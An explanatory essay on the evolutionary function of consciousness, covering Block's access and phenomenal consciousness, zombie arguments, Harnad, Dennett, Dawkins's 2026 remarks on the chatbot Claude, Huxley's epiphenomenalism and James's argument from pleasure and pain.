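# Why Consciousness Would Have Evolved, and Whether Identifying It with a Brain Rhythm Answers the Question

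## What is being asked when we ask what consciousness is for?

Researchers who study the evolution of consciousness ask how some living things came to have experiences, such as pain or the taste of coffee, and whether those experiences helped them survive and breed. The British biologist Richard Dawkins raised the question in a May 2026 essay for the online magazine UnHerd, after long conversations with the chatbot Claude. Gizmodo quoted him asking, "If these creatures are not conscious, then what the hell is consciousness for?" He also wondered why natural selection had not instead produced capable animals that feel nothing, in a passage that the biologist Jerry Coyne reprinted in *Dawkins* (2026) on his site Why Evolution Is True.

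Dawkins has since become less sure about the chatbot. When Peter Hoskin asked him for *Dawkins’s leap of faith* (2026) whether he still thought it might be conscious, he said, "I don't know." The question of why consciousness evolved does not depend on chatbots, and Dawkins had already called consciousness "the most profound mystery facing modern biology" fifty years earlier in *The Selfish Gene*. Asking what consciousness is for raises several questions, because "consciousness" and "for" each have more than one meaning.

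### Experience and access

A doctor who says a patient has regained consciousness means the patient is awake. Other people use the word for self-awareness, or for attention. In their *Introduction* to a 2025 journal issue on the evolutionary functions of consciousness, the biologist Tecumseh Fitch and the philosophers Colin Allen and Adina Roskies warn that the different things people call consciousness almost certainly have different functions. So anyone who proposes a function for consciousness has to say which of these things they mean.

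Dawkins's question is about phenomenal consciousness, or experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is "something it is like" for the subject to be in it. It is hard to give a much better definition. The philosopher Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, admitted that he could not define phenomenal consciousness without circularity and could only point to examples like seeing, smelling and being in pain.

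Block contrasted phenomenal consciousness with access consciousness. Information is access-conscious when its owner can use it in reasoning, in the deliberate control of action and in speech. He did not require speech, because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

Block's everyday example is a person deep in conversation while a pneumatic drill digs up the street outside. At noon she suddenly realises that the drill has been running for some time. On Block's reading, there was something it was like for her to hear the noise all along, but she had no access to it until noon, when it began to play a part in her thinking.

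*Access and what it is like* (1995), one of the replies *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed alongside Block's article, denies that the drill example shows one kind of consciousness occurring without the other. One reason to doubt the example is that if a friend had asked her at five to twelve whether the street was noisy, she would probably have said yes, and that looks a lot like access. Block granted that the two concepts might refer to the same thing. In *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* (1996) he compared them to the concepts of water and H2O, which are different concepts of the same stuff. So the distinction is between two concepts, and whether they correspond to separate things in the brain is a further question.

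The distinction matters here because access has an obvious use. An animal that can reason with what it perceives, and act on the result, will do better than one that cannot. Block complained that writers on the subject identify this use and then credit it to experience, without arguing that experience is responsible for it. We still need to explain why there is also something it is like to be such an animal.

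### Two senses of "for"

Asking what a trait is for can mean two things. Its causal-role function is what it does now within the organism, so a physiologist would say that the heart is for pumping blood. Its selected function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it, so an evolutionary biologist may instead explain what hearts did for the animals that first had them and why those animals left more descendants. In *Consciousness at sea*, the philosopher Irina Mikhalevich (2025) calls these two senses "proximate" and "ultimate", and notes that the first often gives clues to the second.

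What a trait does now can differ from what it evolved to do, and Fitch and colleagues use feathers to show how. In living birds, down keeps in heat, coloured crests and plumes attract mates, and some feathers even make sounds. Only the wing feathers suit flight, with a lopsided, curved shape that generates lift. Fossils show that dinosaurs had feathers before any of them could fly under their own power, so feathers cannot have originally been for flight. Ostriches descend from birds that flew, and they still have wing feathers. These may help them control their temperature or put on a display, but they are no longer used for flight, which shaped them. Someone who studied only ostriches could describe everything their feathers do today and still get the feathers' history wrong.

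Biologists call a trait an adaptation if it spread because it helped organisms survive or reproduce. An adaptation need not work every time. Vision is one, even though people suffer visual illusions. A trait is an exaptation if selection favoured it for one job and it later took on another. Mikhalevich's example is again the feather, which may have spread because it kept animals warm and only later proved useful for flying.

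A by-product, or spandrel, is a trait that exists because it comes with something else that selection favoured. The heart's thumping comes with its pumping, and no biologist thinks that animals with noisier hearts had more offspring. Doctors find the noise useful, which shows that a trait can have a use today without having spread because of that use. Mikhalevich adds the frozen accident, a trait that has no function and isn't linked to anything that does.

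All of these are open for consciousness, at least to begin with. Experience might be useful now and yet have arisen as a by-product. For example, selection may have favoured valence, the goodness or badness of a mental state, and Mikhalevich argues that experience would then be a by-product unless it and valence are parts of a single trait. She also objects to the usual question of what the adaptive function of consciousness is, because asking this assumes that it has one. She would rather ask how consciousness evolved.

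### Tinbergen's four questions

Function is only one of the things a biologist can ask about a trait. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology (the biological study of behaviour), distinguished four questions that people tend to confuse when they ask why an animal does something. Biologists now apply them to traits of all kinds.

| Question | Asked about feathers | Asked about consciousness |
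|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | How does the shape of a wing feather produce lift? | What in the brain is responsible for experience? |
| Adaptive value | What did feathers do for the survival and breeding of their owners? | What did experience do for the survival and breeding of its owners? |
| Evolutionary history | When did feathers appear, and in which animals? | When did experience appear, and in which animals? |
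| Development | How does a feather grow in a chick? | When does experience begin in a growing individual? |

The answers constrain one another, so a discovery about the mechanism of consciousness would settle much of its evolutionary history. Fitch and colleagues point out that if experience depended on the neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain that only mammals have, then fish, frogs and birds would have no experience. If it depended on the brainstem instead, most or all vertebrates would have it, because the brainstem has changed little across them.

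Neuroscientists could know exactly which cells are responsible for experience, and which species have those cells, without knowing what adaptive value experience had for any of those species, or whether it had any. Knowing what a trait is for also doesn't explain how it develops. Wings are for flying, but that doesn't tell us how a feather grows, and bats fly without feathers. Likewise, a full account of when experience begins in a human infant would leave open why the infant's distant ancestors came to have it.

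Theories that tie consciousness to a particular kind of brain activity primarily answer the question about mechanism. Several of them tie it to a brain rhythm.

### What a brain rhythm is

Nerve cells carry small electric currents. One cell's current is too weak to measure from outside the head, but when many neighbouring cells become more and less active in step, their currents add up, and the combined voltage rises and falls repeatedly. This repeating rise and fall is a brain rhythm. Scientists sort rhythms by speed, in cycles per second, or hertz.

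Researchers usually record brain rhythms with electroencephalography (EEG). A technician attaches electrodes to the scalp, and an amplifier tracks the tiny voltage differences between them. The German psychiatrist Hans Berger developed the method for use on people. According to *The alpha rhythm* (Jensen and Bonnefond, 2026), he hoped to find a physical sign of "psychic energy" and had already tried measuring the brain's blood flow and temperature, without stable results. He made his first human EEG recordings on patients missing part of the skull, and later recorded from colleagues and relatives.

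In 1924 Berger found a wave of about ten cycles a second, which he named the alpha rhythm. It was larger over the gaps in his patients' skulls, which was good evidence that it came from the brain and not from another source such as twitching muscles. Researchers today usually put the alpha band at roughly 8 to 13 hertz. The rhythm is strongest over the back of the head, near the brain's visual areas, when a person rests with closed eyes.

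The Cambridge physiologist Edgar Adrian and his colleague Bryan Matthews doubted all this, but when they repeated the work in 1934, they confirmed most of it. They also found that light alone did not abolish the alpha rhythm, which could appear while a person looked at a blank, uniform field. It shrank when there was something to look at, and they concluded that attention made the difference. For decades afterwards, scientists thought alpha was a sign of an idling brain. Jensen and Bonnefond now argue that it reflects the brain actively damping activity in regions that a task does not need.

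An electrode on the scalp cannot show directly where a rhythm starts, because currents spread through the brain and skull. Berger thought the whole cortex, the brain's outer layer, produced the alpha rhythm, while Adrian and Matthews traced it to an area at the back. The strongest sources are towards the back, but other parts of the cortex also generate it.

The gamma band is faster, above about 30 hertz. It matters here mainly because Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch proposed in 1990 that synchronized firing at 35 to 75 hertz among cells in the sensory areas of the cortex is central to experience.

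### Accompanying, producing and being

Suppose somebody claims that consciousness is an alpha rhythm. This invented example is simpler than real theories, but it shows how much depends on what "is" means.

A cautious researcher might claim only that the rhythm accompanies experience, appearing in the recording when people have experiences and disappearing when they do not. Neuroscientists call such activity a neural correlate. A falling barometer accompanies a storm but does not cause it, because low air pressure causes both. Some other process in the brain could similarly drive both the rhythm and the experience.

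A bolder claim is that the rhythm produces experience. If so, the rhythm and the experience are two things, a cause and its effect, and stopping the rhythm should stop the experience unless something else could also produce it.

Identity theory makes the stronger claim that the rhythm and the experience are one thing described in two ways. Water is H2O, so nobody looks for a process by which H2O produces water. Likewise, if experience is an alpha rhythm, there is no extra step in which the rhythm produces experience.

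Recordings alone cannot decide between these claims, since all of them predict that the rhythm and experience will occur together. We can learn more by interfering with the rhythm. If experience continued unchanged without it, that would be strong evidence against both the production and identity claims. If experience stopped, that would fit both equally well, and we would have to choose between them on other grounds, such as simplicity.

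Whether experience is the rhythm or is produced by it affects how we explain its function. If experience is the rhythm, then it does whatever the rhythm does, and selection favoured it for the same reasons it favoured the rhythm. If the rhythm instead produces experience, selection could have favoured the rhythm for its other effects, and experience might be a by-product, like the noise of the heart.

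Block made similar distinctions about a model in which experience passes information to the systems that control reasoning and action. Experience might merely accompany this transfer of information, help carry it out, or be the transfer itself. Writers on the brain often draw these distinctions less carefully. Fitch and colleagues observe that neuroscientists say they are looking for the processes that "support, enable or underlie" experience, and Block himself summarizes Crick and Koch as holding that the oscillation is "at the heart of" it. Those phrases could describe either a cause of experience or experience itself.

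## Why think evolution could have managed without experience?

Many philosophers and scientists suspect that natural selection could have produced animals as capable as we are that felt nothing. If it could, it is hard to see how selection explains why we do feel things. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. Natural selection favours a trait only for its effects on what an animal does and how its body works.
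2. Whatever an animal does with experience, something could also do without it.
3. So natural selection cannot explain why animals have experience.

Hardly anyone disputes that selection works only through effects. Fitch and colleagues, who expect experience to have functions, agree that a feeling with no outward consequences could not have evolved for a purpose. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad starts from the same point in *Turing Indistinguishability and the Blind Watchmaker* (2000) but concludes that experience cannot be an adaptation. They disagree over whether anything without experience could do what animals do with it. Writers who say this is possible do not all mean the same thing.

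### Zombies

Flanagan and Polger (1995), in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, defend a modest form of the claim, which they call conscious inessentialism. On this view, something without experience could in principle perform any intelligent activity, such as playing chess or finding the way home, even though people may have experiences while they do it. Flanagan and Polger don't claim that people could do these things without experience, and they add that experience might still be essential to our particular kind of intelligent life.

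Philosophers call such a creature a zombie. It acts exactly like a person, crying out when it burns its hand and talking about its holidays, but it has no conscious experience.

Philosophers define zombies differently. For Flanagan and Polger, a zombie only has to behave like us, and its insides could be quite different. They ask why an artificial brain shouldn't be possible if artificial hearts and kidneys are. David Chalmers's zombie is a physical duplicate of a person. He holds that such a duplicate is logically possible, meaning roughly that the idea contains no contradiction. Cottrell (1999) quotes Chalmers's 1996 conclusion that any account of physical processes is as true of his zombie twin as it is of Chalmers himself, so it doesn't explain why Chalmers has experiences.

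Natural selection is an account of this kind. It concerns genes, bodies, births and deaths, and all of these could be the same for the twin and its ancestors as for Chalmers and his. A biologist could then describe the twin's whole evolutionary history correctly even though the twin felt nothing.

People who think the mind is physical will not accept that a physical duplicate without experience is possible. *Zapping the zombies* explains that philosophers widely accept that if such duplicates are even possible, physical facts cannot fully account for consciousness. Flanagan and Polger note that anyone who takes mental states to be brain states will deny that two identical brains could differ in this way. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2008), in *Functions of Consciousness*, thinks every naturalistic account rules out such duplicates. So anyone who uses them to show that evolution cannot explain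 experience first has to show that experience is not purely physical.

Zombies that merely behave like us raise a different difficulty, because our behaviour includes talking about our experiences. In 1994 the philosopher Todd Moody imagined a planet whose inhabitants live much as we do but feel nothing. He granted that a zombie raised among us could learn words like "dream" and "pain". But he thought a population made up entirely of zombies would never invent them, and that visitors could recognise the zombies by the absence of such words.

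Flanagan and Polger replied with stories about how the words might arise. Zombies might notice that their companions walk into trees unless their eyes point the right way, and call pointing one's eyes that way "seeing". If their speech centres stayed active while they slept, they might recite the output in the morning and call it a "dream". Flanagan and Polger thought it extremely unlikely that zombies would come up with such a vocabulary, and insisted only that it was possible.

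Dennett (1995), in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, argued that they had conceded too much. Zombies by definition behave as we do, so they are exactly as likely as we are to invent these words. They would also dread the dentist, have sexual fantasies and wonder why pain has to hurt so much. Dennett believed that philosophers find zombies easy to imagine because they picture something much simpler than this. He thought that a fully imagined zombie would not really differ from a conscious person. On his view, explaining how creatures with all those abilities evolved would answer every real question about consciousness.

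### Taking the feeling away

Harnad asks anyone who thinks experience has survival value to name the advantage of doing something consciously, describe the mechanism inside the animal that makes it possible, and explain how the advantage would disappear if exactly the same mechanism ran without consciousness. This challenge does not require imagining a whole planet of zombies.

Harnad's first example is pain. An animal with an injured leg feels pain, so it rests the leg and afterwards avoids whatever hurt it. But if its nerves detected the damage and made it rest the leg and learn to avoid the cause, all without any feeling, the leg would heal just as well. Harnad treats fear, attention, memory and reasoning the same way. Each time, he says, the advantage comes from the mechanism, and it stays intact "if you simply subtract the consciousness from it".

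The "Blind Watchmaker" in Harnad's title is Dawkins's name for natural selection, which produces what looks like design without foresight. Harnad adds that selection cannot detect feelings either. It can favour animals that avoid injury, but it cannot favour those that feel pain over those that avoid injury equally well without feeling it.

Harnad accepts that we have experiences, but he thinks they somehow accompany the brain activity that produces our behaviour without helping to produce it. He suspects people want experience to be useful because of how it feels to choose. When we do something consciously, our choice seems to have made it happen, so we assume that consciousness must help to cause what we do.

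### Why hearts have a function anyway

The heart has a function even though a machine can also pump blood, so the possibility of doing a job some other way doesn't show that a trait has no function. Fitch and colleagues trace the heart back more than half a billion years, to pulsing tubes that probably carried oxygen and nutrients more efficiently around the bodies of early animals. Those animals did better than rivals with poorer circulation, which explains why hearts evolved even though a machine can now do the same job.

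So the three-step argument does not work. It needs the further assumption that selection can favour a trait for doing something only if nothing else could have done it, and the heart is a counterexample. Seth similarly points out that experience may help cause a behaviour in the animals that have it, even if the behaviour doesn't require it.

Harnad could fairly answer that he never proposed to replace experience with something else. Surgeons who fit an artificial heart replace one pump with another, and the patient would die if they took the heart out and put nothing in. Harnad wants us to see that if we took experience out and put nothing in its place, the animal would carry on exactly as before. If that is right, experience is like the sound a heart makes, which the heart doesn't need in order to pump.

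We also understand hearts far better than we understand experience. Once we know how the muscle squeezes and the valves open, we cannot coherently imagine all the parts working normally in a living body while the blood stays still. Yet many people find they can imagine every nerve cell in a brain working normally while nobody feels anything.

Dennett distrusted this kind of imagining and parodied it with a thesis he called "health inessentialism", which says that people need good health to pole-vault, but in principle something that wasn't healthy at all could do it. This makes the purpose of health seem mysterious only to someone who thinks of health as an extra part that we could remove while every organ went on working perfectly. Dennett took consciousness to be a large collection of abilities to handle information, which arose for many different reasons, so he thought nobody could remove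 it and keep the abilities.

Dennett's parody shows that being able to say "the same mechanism, without the consciousness" doesn't guarantee that the words describe anything possible. It doesn't prove that experience is like health, though. People can see that a body in which everything works is a healthy one, but they can't see in the same way that a brain in which everything works is one that feels.

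Harnad has an argument that doesn't rest on imagination. He says that if experience made a difference beyond what the brain's mechanism does, it would have to be a non-physical force, which would put the conservation laws of physics at risk. This is a good reason to reject a separate mental force, but experience might still be part of the mechanism, or the working of some part of it. It would then have physical effects, and nobody could remove it without changing the mechanism. Harnad could reply that the mechanism would still explain everything. But it wouldn't follow that experience did nothing, just as it doesn't follow that water does nothing because H2O explains all its effects.

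Harnad's version is valid, since selection cannot favour something that makes no difference. But its key premise, that nothing would change without experience, comes very close to epiphenomenalism, the view that the brain causes experience but experience has no effects. Anyone who doubts that view has no reason to accept the premise.

### What evolution had to work with

Logical possibility is a very weak requirement. Flanagan and Polger give the example of the Pope and Mother Teresa having a picnic on the Moon, which was consistent with both logic and the laws of nature, though nobody expected it to happen. They think that zombies are possible in this sense, and that, as far as anyone knows, very intelligent creatures could even evolve without experience under the laws of nature.

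Nobody has established which physical conditions produce experience, so nobody can say whether a creature made of nerve cells could have our abilities without it. We know of no law that rules out such a creature, but we might not recognise such a law if we saw it.

Evolution also has far fewer options than an engineer. Selection can favour only variants that turn up in a population, each a modified version of its parents, and every intermediate form has to survive. No mammal could have evolved a steel pump, for example. Similarly, perhaps every brain that could have evolved from the brains of early animals, and that could do what ours does, has experience. An unfeeling equivalent might be something that engineers could build one day but our ancestors could never have evolved.

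Even if evolution could have taken another route, experience might still have a function on the route it took. Harnad himself points out that horseshoe crabs, mammals and the photocell at the bank detect light with quite different equipment. A mammal's retina is still for seeing. It spread because the mammals' ancestors did better with it than similar animals did without it, regardless of how crabs detect light.

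If animals that felt nothing had lived alongside our ancestors, competed with them, and managed just as well on the same resources, selection would not have favoured the ones with feelings. We would then have to explain our having experience by luck, or by a link with some other trait that selection did favour. Flanagan and Polger ask whether there were "competing zombie hominids" who lost out, and if there weren't, why not. Settling this would take evidence about animals that actually lived, which a thought experiment can't supply.

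Flanagan and Polger therefore allow that selection might explain experience, and they suspect that experience does help humans learn. But they argue that nobody has explained convincingly why evolution produced creatures that feel rather than ones that don't, and they test several proposals to show this. Some people say that experience is for learning, but computers learn without it, as people often do. Lust may seem obviously useful, but male luna moths fly for miles towards a female's scent, and sensors that triggered the flight without lust would get them there just as well. Dennett replied that he saw no reason to think that luna moths feel lust.

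All of this shows that unfeeling systems can do a great deal, but not that any of them could do everything a human does, or that one could have evolved from our ancestors.

### Would finding a function get rid of zombies?

Fitch and colleagues try to reverse the argument. If experience has a function that nothing else in the animal performs, an animal without experience could not carry out that function or do anything that depends on it, so it could not behave exactly like a conscious one. Their example is pain. If the painfulness of an injury is necessary for learning to avoid the place where it happened, a zombie might shout "Ouch!" convincingly but would not learn to stay away. Its behaviour would then differ from a conscious animal's, and the intuition that zombies are possible would be false.

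Fitch and colleagues admit that this could look like begging the question, because philosophers invented zombies precisely to suggest that experience is independent of behaviour and of the brain. They answer that accepting that suggestion means giving up too early. A few centuries ago people thought that life needed a divine spark, and biologists went on to explain it as a complicated set of physical processes. Fitch and colleagues bet that consciousness will be explained in the same way.

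Whether they beg the question depends on which zombie they have in mind. They do if it is Chalmers's physical duplicate. Suppose researchers found that animals learn to avoid a place only when they feel pain there. Chalmers could accept the result and say that the nerve activity accompanying the pain caused the learning, and that his twin has the same nerve activity. He could give the same reply to any experiment of this kind. The comparison with life gives some reason to hope that his position will come to look as odd as belief in a divine spark does now, but it does not refute him.

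Another weakness of the reply is that it doesn't rule out a zombie that only has to behave like us. Even if nothing else in an animal performs the function of experience, something else might be able to. The heart is the only pump most of us have, but artificial hearts are possible. Similarly, a differently built creature might learn to avoid dangerous places without pain.

But explaining why we evolved to have experience doesn't require ruling out every zombie. Whether pain helps real animals learn is an ordinary scientific question, and a biologist can propose that it does without assuming the conclusion. If pain does help them learn, then experience has effects in those animals, and selection could have favoured it.

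### Dawkins and the competent zombie

In *If a machine can make jokes and write poetry*, the UnHerd essay that reopened the question, Dawkins (2026) reasons about consciousness as a Darwinian would about any elaborate trait. Beavers would not waste time building dams if the dams did nothing for them. Brains have evolved consciousness, an elaborate faculty, so it should give some advantage. Dawkins concludes that some competence should be possible only for a conscious being.

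He then describes what Claude can do. In a couple of seconds it wrote him a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, followed by others in Scots and Gaelic and in the styles of several poets. He thought its discussion of the novel he was writing was very subtle. He concluded that such chatbots are at least as competent as any evolved organism. If they are unconscious, he says, then a "competent zombie" could survive perfectly well, and it is hard to explain why evolution produced conscious organisms instead.

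The argument is weakest where it assumes that if consciousness gives an advantage, it must give a competence that only conscious beings can have. Hearts give their owners an advantage even though other things can pump blood. A chatbot that writes sonnets without experience would show that experience is not necessary for writing sonnets, but not that experience does nothing for poets. A chatbot also doesn't have to find food, escape from predators or raise young, so its success is little evidence about whether an animal could do these things without feeling anything.

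One of Dawkins's three possible answers to his own question is that experience might be a by-product, like the whistle on a steam engine, a comparison made by the biologist T. H. Huxley. Dawkins also compares it to computers, which were designed for arithmetic but turned out to be good at languages and chess. This is a different idea, because a computer's skill at chess is useful, whereas the whistle does nothing to move the train.

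Dawkins next suggests that pain has to be "unimpeachably painful". If an injury only raised a painless red flag in the brain, an animal after honey could ignore the flag and let the bees sting it to death. Real pain is harder to ignore. This explains why a warning should be strong, but Harnad would ask why a strong warning has to be felt. A brain could give an unfelt signal so much priority that no appetite ever outweighed it. Dawkins would need to show that brains could not evolve to do this, or that it would work less well than felt pain, and he does not try.

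He also wonders whether there are two ways of being competent, one with experience and one without. Life on Earth might have taken the conscious way and life on another planet the zombie way.

Dawkins's critics mostly attacked what he said about Claude. Seth, in The Nerve, accused him of arguing from personal incredulity, the mistake Dawkins's own books warn against, and credited the point to the AI researcher Gary Marcus. Seth gave three reasons to doubt that Claude is conscious. People readily see consciousness where there is none, especially in anything that uses language. Chatbots learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of talk about experience. And people who think a chatbot is conscious are assuming that the right computation is enough for consciousness, which Seth thinks is wrong.

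Chatbots learn from human writing, which also limits what they can show about zombies. Moody granted that a zombie raised among people could learn to talk as they do, and Claude, if it has no experience, is a zombie of that kind. Nobody has seen a population without experience invent such talk on its own.

Even if Claude performs as well as Dawkins says, we still have to choose between explanations. Perhaps Claude is conscious, because performance like this requires experience. Or perhaps it doesn't require experience, and for a long time everything that could write fluently just happened to be conscious, which is the explanation Defector's *The Claude Delusion* favors. In that case, experience might do nothing for us, or it might be how we do something that Claude does by other means. Claude's performance can't help us choose between these last two possibilities, since it would be the same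 either way.

Jerry Coyne discussed Dawkins's three answers on Why Evolution Is True. He thought consciousness might be a by-product, but its appearance in later animals suggested to him that it had an advantage. Dawkins's idea about pain made a lot of sense to him. He rejected the idea of two equally good routes because, if zombies were just as competent, genes for consciousness would have had no advantage. That objection would hold if zombies and conscious animals competed, but in Dawkins's story they live on different planets, and conscious animals on Earth only had to do better than the other animals around them. Seth thought scientists still don't have a good explanation of what consciousness is for, and he called Dawkins's suggestion about pain "not a bad idea".

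In his November interview with Hoskin for the magazine Prospect, Dawkins said that he had "perhaps foolishly" exposed himself to criticism over Claude. He accepted that evolution produced us and engineers produced chatbots. But he still asked people who think that a future machine might be conscious, and that today's are not, what the future machine could do to convince them that it was conscious, beyond what Claude already does.

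He also told Hoskin that consciousness seems to emerge when brains get complicated enough. If so, selection may have favoured complicated brains for what they could do, and experience may have started out as a by-product.

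## Does experience cause anything at all?

Dawkins took the steam whistle from the Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley, who compared consciousness to it. A locomotive's whistle blows while the engine is working but has no influence on the machinery. In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), Huxley argued that feelings accompany the working of the brain in the same way. On his view, when a greyhound chases a hare, light from the hare acts on the dog's eyes and brain. The brain then causes both the chase and the desire to catch the hare, but the desire does not cause the chase.

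Epiphenomenalism holds that experience has no physical effects at all. The comparison with a steam whistle makes the view sound milder than it is, because a real whistle uses up steam and can warn people off the track. Epiphenomenalism also goes further than the idea that experience arose as a by-product. Dessalles and Zalla (1996), in *On the Evolution of Phenomenal Consciousness*, give the human chin as an example of a by-product, since it appeared because the face and jaw shrank. But a chin is a solid object that could later become useful and be favored by selection, whereas an experience with no effects could not.

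### Frogs and a French sergeant

Huxley thought it obvious that the nervous system causes feelings, since anyone can test this by pricking himself with a pin. But he saw no evidence that feelings ever affect the nervous system in turn.

Huxley's main evidence came from frogs. A person with a severed spinal cord feels nothing in the legs, but the legs still draw up if someone tickles the feet. Huxley concluded that the cord below the cut is not conscious, and that the same is probably true of a frog. Yet if an experimenter cuts a frog's cord and puts acid on its side, below the cut, the frog wipes the acid off with the nearest foot. If the experimenter holds that leg still, the frog eventually reaches across with the other one. A frog that has lost only the front part of its brain also swims when it lands in water, climbs carefully to keep its balance on a turning hand, and jumps around a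 book that stands between it and the light.

Huxley's human case was a French sergeant whose skull had been fractured by a bullet in battle. Some months later he began to have attacks that lasted fifteen to thirty hours. During an attack he walked about, dressed, ate and smoked, but showed no pain when his doctor stuck pins in him, and he drank vinegar as readily as water. Once he sang three songs, apparently mistaking sunlight from a window for footlights. Another time he wrote a letter while the sheets were taken from under his pen one after another. He then read over the last sheet, which was blank except for his signature, and put in corrections where the missing words would have been. Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the sergeant was unconscious, but he thought the frog experiments made it a reasonable assumption.

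If Huxley was right about the frogs, complicated and well-aimed movements can happen without experience. As with artificial hearts, this doesn't show that experience does nothing in the animals that have it. He also claimed that a frog walks, hops and swims just as well without consciousness, but by his own account the frog without the front of its brain will starve unless someone puts food in its mouth. The surgeon removed brain tissue along with any consciousness, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them the frog needed to feed itself.

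Some of Huxley's contemporaries drew the opposite conclusion from similar facts. They reasoned that the upper brain acts intelligently because it is conscious, so a spinal cord that acts intelligently must have a dim consciousness of its own. William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, remarked that such arguments could "eat each other up to all eternity".

Epiphenomenalists had a second reason for their view. The mathematician W. K. Clifford held that an unbroken series of physical events leads from the light entering a person's eye to the movement that follows. If every step has a complete physical explanation, feelings have nothing left to cause. Clifford compared the will to a coupling between railway carriages made of the friendship between the stoker and the guard. James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), agreed that nobody can picture the idea of a beefsteak binding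 two molecules together. But he replied that since David Hume nobody has been able to picture how anything binds them, so it is unfair to complain only about ideas. This is a good answer to the complaint that mental causes are unimaginable, but it does not address Clifford's claim that the physical causes are enough.

Huxley extended his view to people. He said the feeling we call will is only a symbol in consciousness of the brain state that causes the act. On this view, James wrote, if we knew enough about Shakespeare's nervous system and surroundings, we could explain every mark and crossing-out in the manuscript of *Hamlet* without mentioning his thoughts. Nor could one feeling cause another. The experience of hearing good news would not make anyone happy, because one brain event would cause the next, and each would produce its own feeling.

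The view still has defenders. *Consciousness does not cause your actions*, an essay published by the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), accepts that hunger and pain are real sensations but denies that they influence our behaviour at all.

### James on pleasure and pain

James first answered Huxley and Clifford in 1879, in *Are We Automata?*, and repeated much of the answer in the *Principles*. He offered what he called circumstantial evidence, some of which he did not fully trust himself. He thought, for example, that a brain as complicated as ours would react almost at random unless consciousness steered it, but he conceded that such a brain might turn out to act sensibly on average anyway. The part that philosophers still argue about concerns pleasure and pain, and it goes like this:

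1. Harmful things mostly feel bad and useful things mostly feel good. Burns, wounds, suffocation and hunger are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant.
2. If feelings affect behaviour, natural selection can explain this. An animal that enjoyed suffocating would hold its head under water, James wrote, and would live for four or five minutes.
3. If feelings do not affect behaviour, selection cannot explain it. An animal that loved the feeling of suffocation would come up for air as promptly as any other and leave just as many offspring.
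4. In that case the match between what feels good and what does good would be a coincidence, and it is too regular for that. So feelings probably do affect behaviour.

James knew there were exceptions. Many people enjoy getting drunk, though it harms them. He answered that drunkenness is too unusual for selection to have dealt with it, and repeated the physiologist Adolf Fick's joke that if the rivers ran with alcohol, we would all either hate it or be able to drink it safely.

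James also considered a more serious objection. Breathing feels like almost nothing until something blocks it, and then it quickly becomes agony. An epiphenomenalist could say that the agony is just a sign that a nervous process has met an obstacle, and that other feelings are signs of the same sort. James replied that this would not explain hunger or tiredness, which do not come from a blocked movement. He added that breathing might have become automatic through habits that our ancestors formed under the guidance of feeling. This second reply assumes that offspring inherit their parents' habits. Many naturalists believed that then, but biologists no longer accept it as an account of how such reflexes evolved.

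### Ten tosses of a coin

We can calculate the probability of James's coincidence in a simple case with five harmful kinds of event (burns, cuts, suffocation, starvation and poisoning) and five useful ones (eating, drinking, sleeping, resting and getting warm). If a coin toss decided whether each kind felt pleasant or unpleasant, there would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely results. All the harmful events would feel bad and all the useful ones good in only one of them, a chance of 1 in 1,024. If we allow at most one exception, ten more results qualify, and the chance rises to 11 in 1,024, or about 1 in 93.

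Suppose that if feelings had effects, selection would almost certainly produce the match. Finding a perfect match would then multiply the odds in favour of James's view by about a thousand.

But almost all of the argument's strength comes from the coin. By tossing it separately for each event, we assumed that any feeling could have gone with any event, and that the feeling of a burn had no bearing on the feeling of a cut. James didn't argue for these assumptions. He saw no reason why burning couldn't be a thrill and breathing a torment if feelings did nothing, but there could still be one. The same problem came up with zombies, which many people find easy to imagine but which may be impossible.

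### Neutrons in our kneecaps

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent has extended James's argument from pleasure and pain to everything we are aware of. In *Night Thoughts of a Quantum Physicist* (1999), he writes that consciousness gives us something like an executive summary of what matters for survival. If it had no effects, we could just as easily have been aware only of how many neutrons our kneecaps contain. He later gave the example of someone running from a tiger. On the epiphenomenalist view, the runner's brain and legs would do exactly the same thing whether the runner was aware of the tiger, of nothing, or of some fact about kneecaps. Evolution could then explain why the runner has a good brain and legs, since they help people survive, but not why the runner is aware of the tiger.

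Kent (2016) adds in *Quanta and Qualia* that if experience has no effects, it is hard to see how we describe our experiences accurately. When someone says "my tooth hurts", the pain would have played no part in producing the words.

In 1999 Kent saw only two serious possibilities. Either science will never explain how consciousness relates to matter, or consciousness acts on matter. He preferred to explore the second, though he acknowledged a serious drawback, which is that the present laws of physics would not fully describe what conscious beings do. We have no other evidence that these laws fail inside the brain. Kent has since proposed looking for small departures from quantum theory in experiments with conscious observers.

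Interactionism is the view that experiences are non-physical and still cause behaviour. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Koksvik (2006) quotes at the start of *In Defence of Interactionism*, called it "a worthy opponent" because evidence could refute it. He expected this to happen eventually, as scientists found more physical explanations.

### Laws that link brain states to feelings

An epiphenomenalist can make James's coincidence much smaller by replying that fixed laws of nature link feelings to brain states, rather than directly to burns and meals. Suppose one law links pain to the brain state that makes animals avoid things, and another links pleasure to the state that makes them seek things out. Animals whose brains enter the avoiding state when they touch fire will live longer than animals whose brains don't, so selection will spread that response. Because of the law, the survivors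 will also feel pain when they touch fire. The same goes for cuts, poison and suffocation. Selection therefore explains why all of these hurt, even though the pain itself has no effects.

On this account, we should toss the coin twice instead of ten times, once for the avoiding state and once for the seeking state. The chance of a match is then 1 in 4. If the two states have to feel opposite, the chance is 1 in 2, and a match hardly needs explaining.

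In *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, the philosopher Alexander Klein argues that epiphenomenalists have missed the depth of the objection. On his reading, James was struck that the pleasures and pains that matter for life follow an inborn pattern, which is tied to brain states and is the same in all human beings. But fixed laws linking brain states to feelings would also produce a pattern like this, since people with similar brains would have similar feelings. The laws don't explain why the pattern is so sensible.

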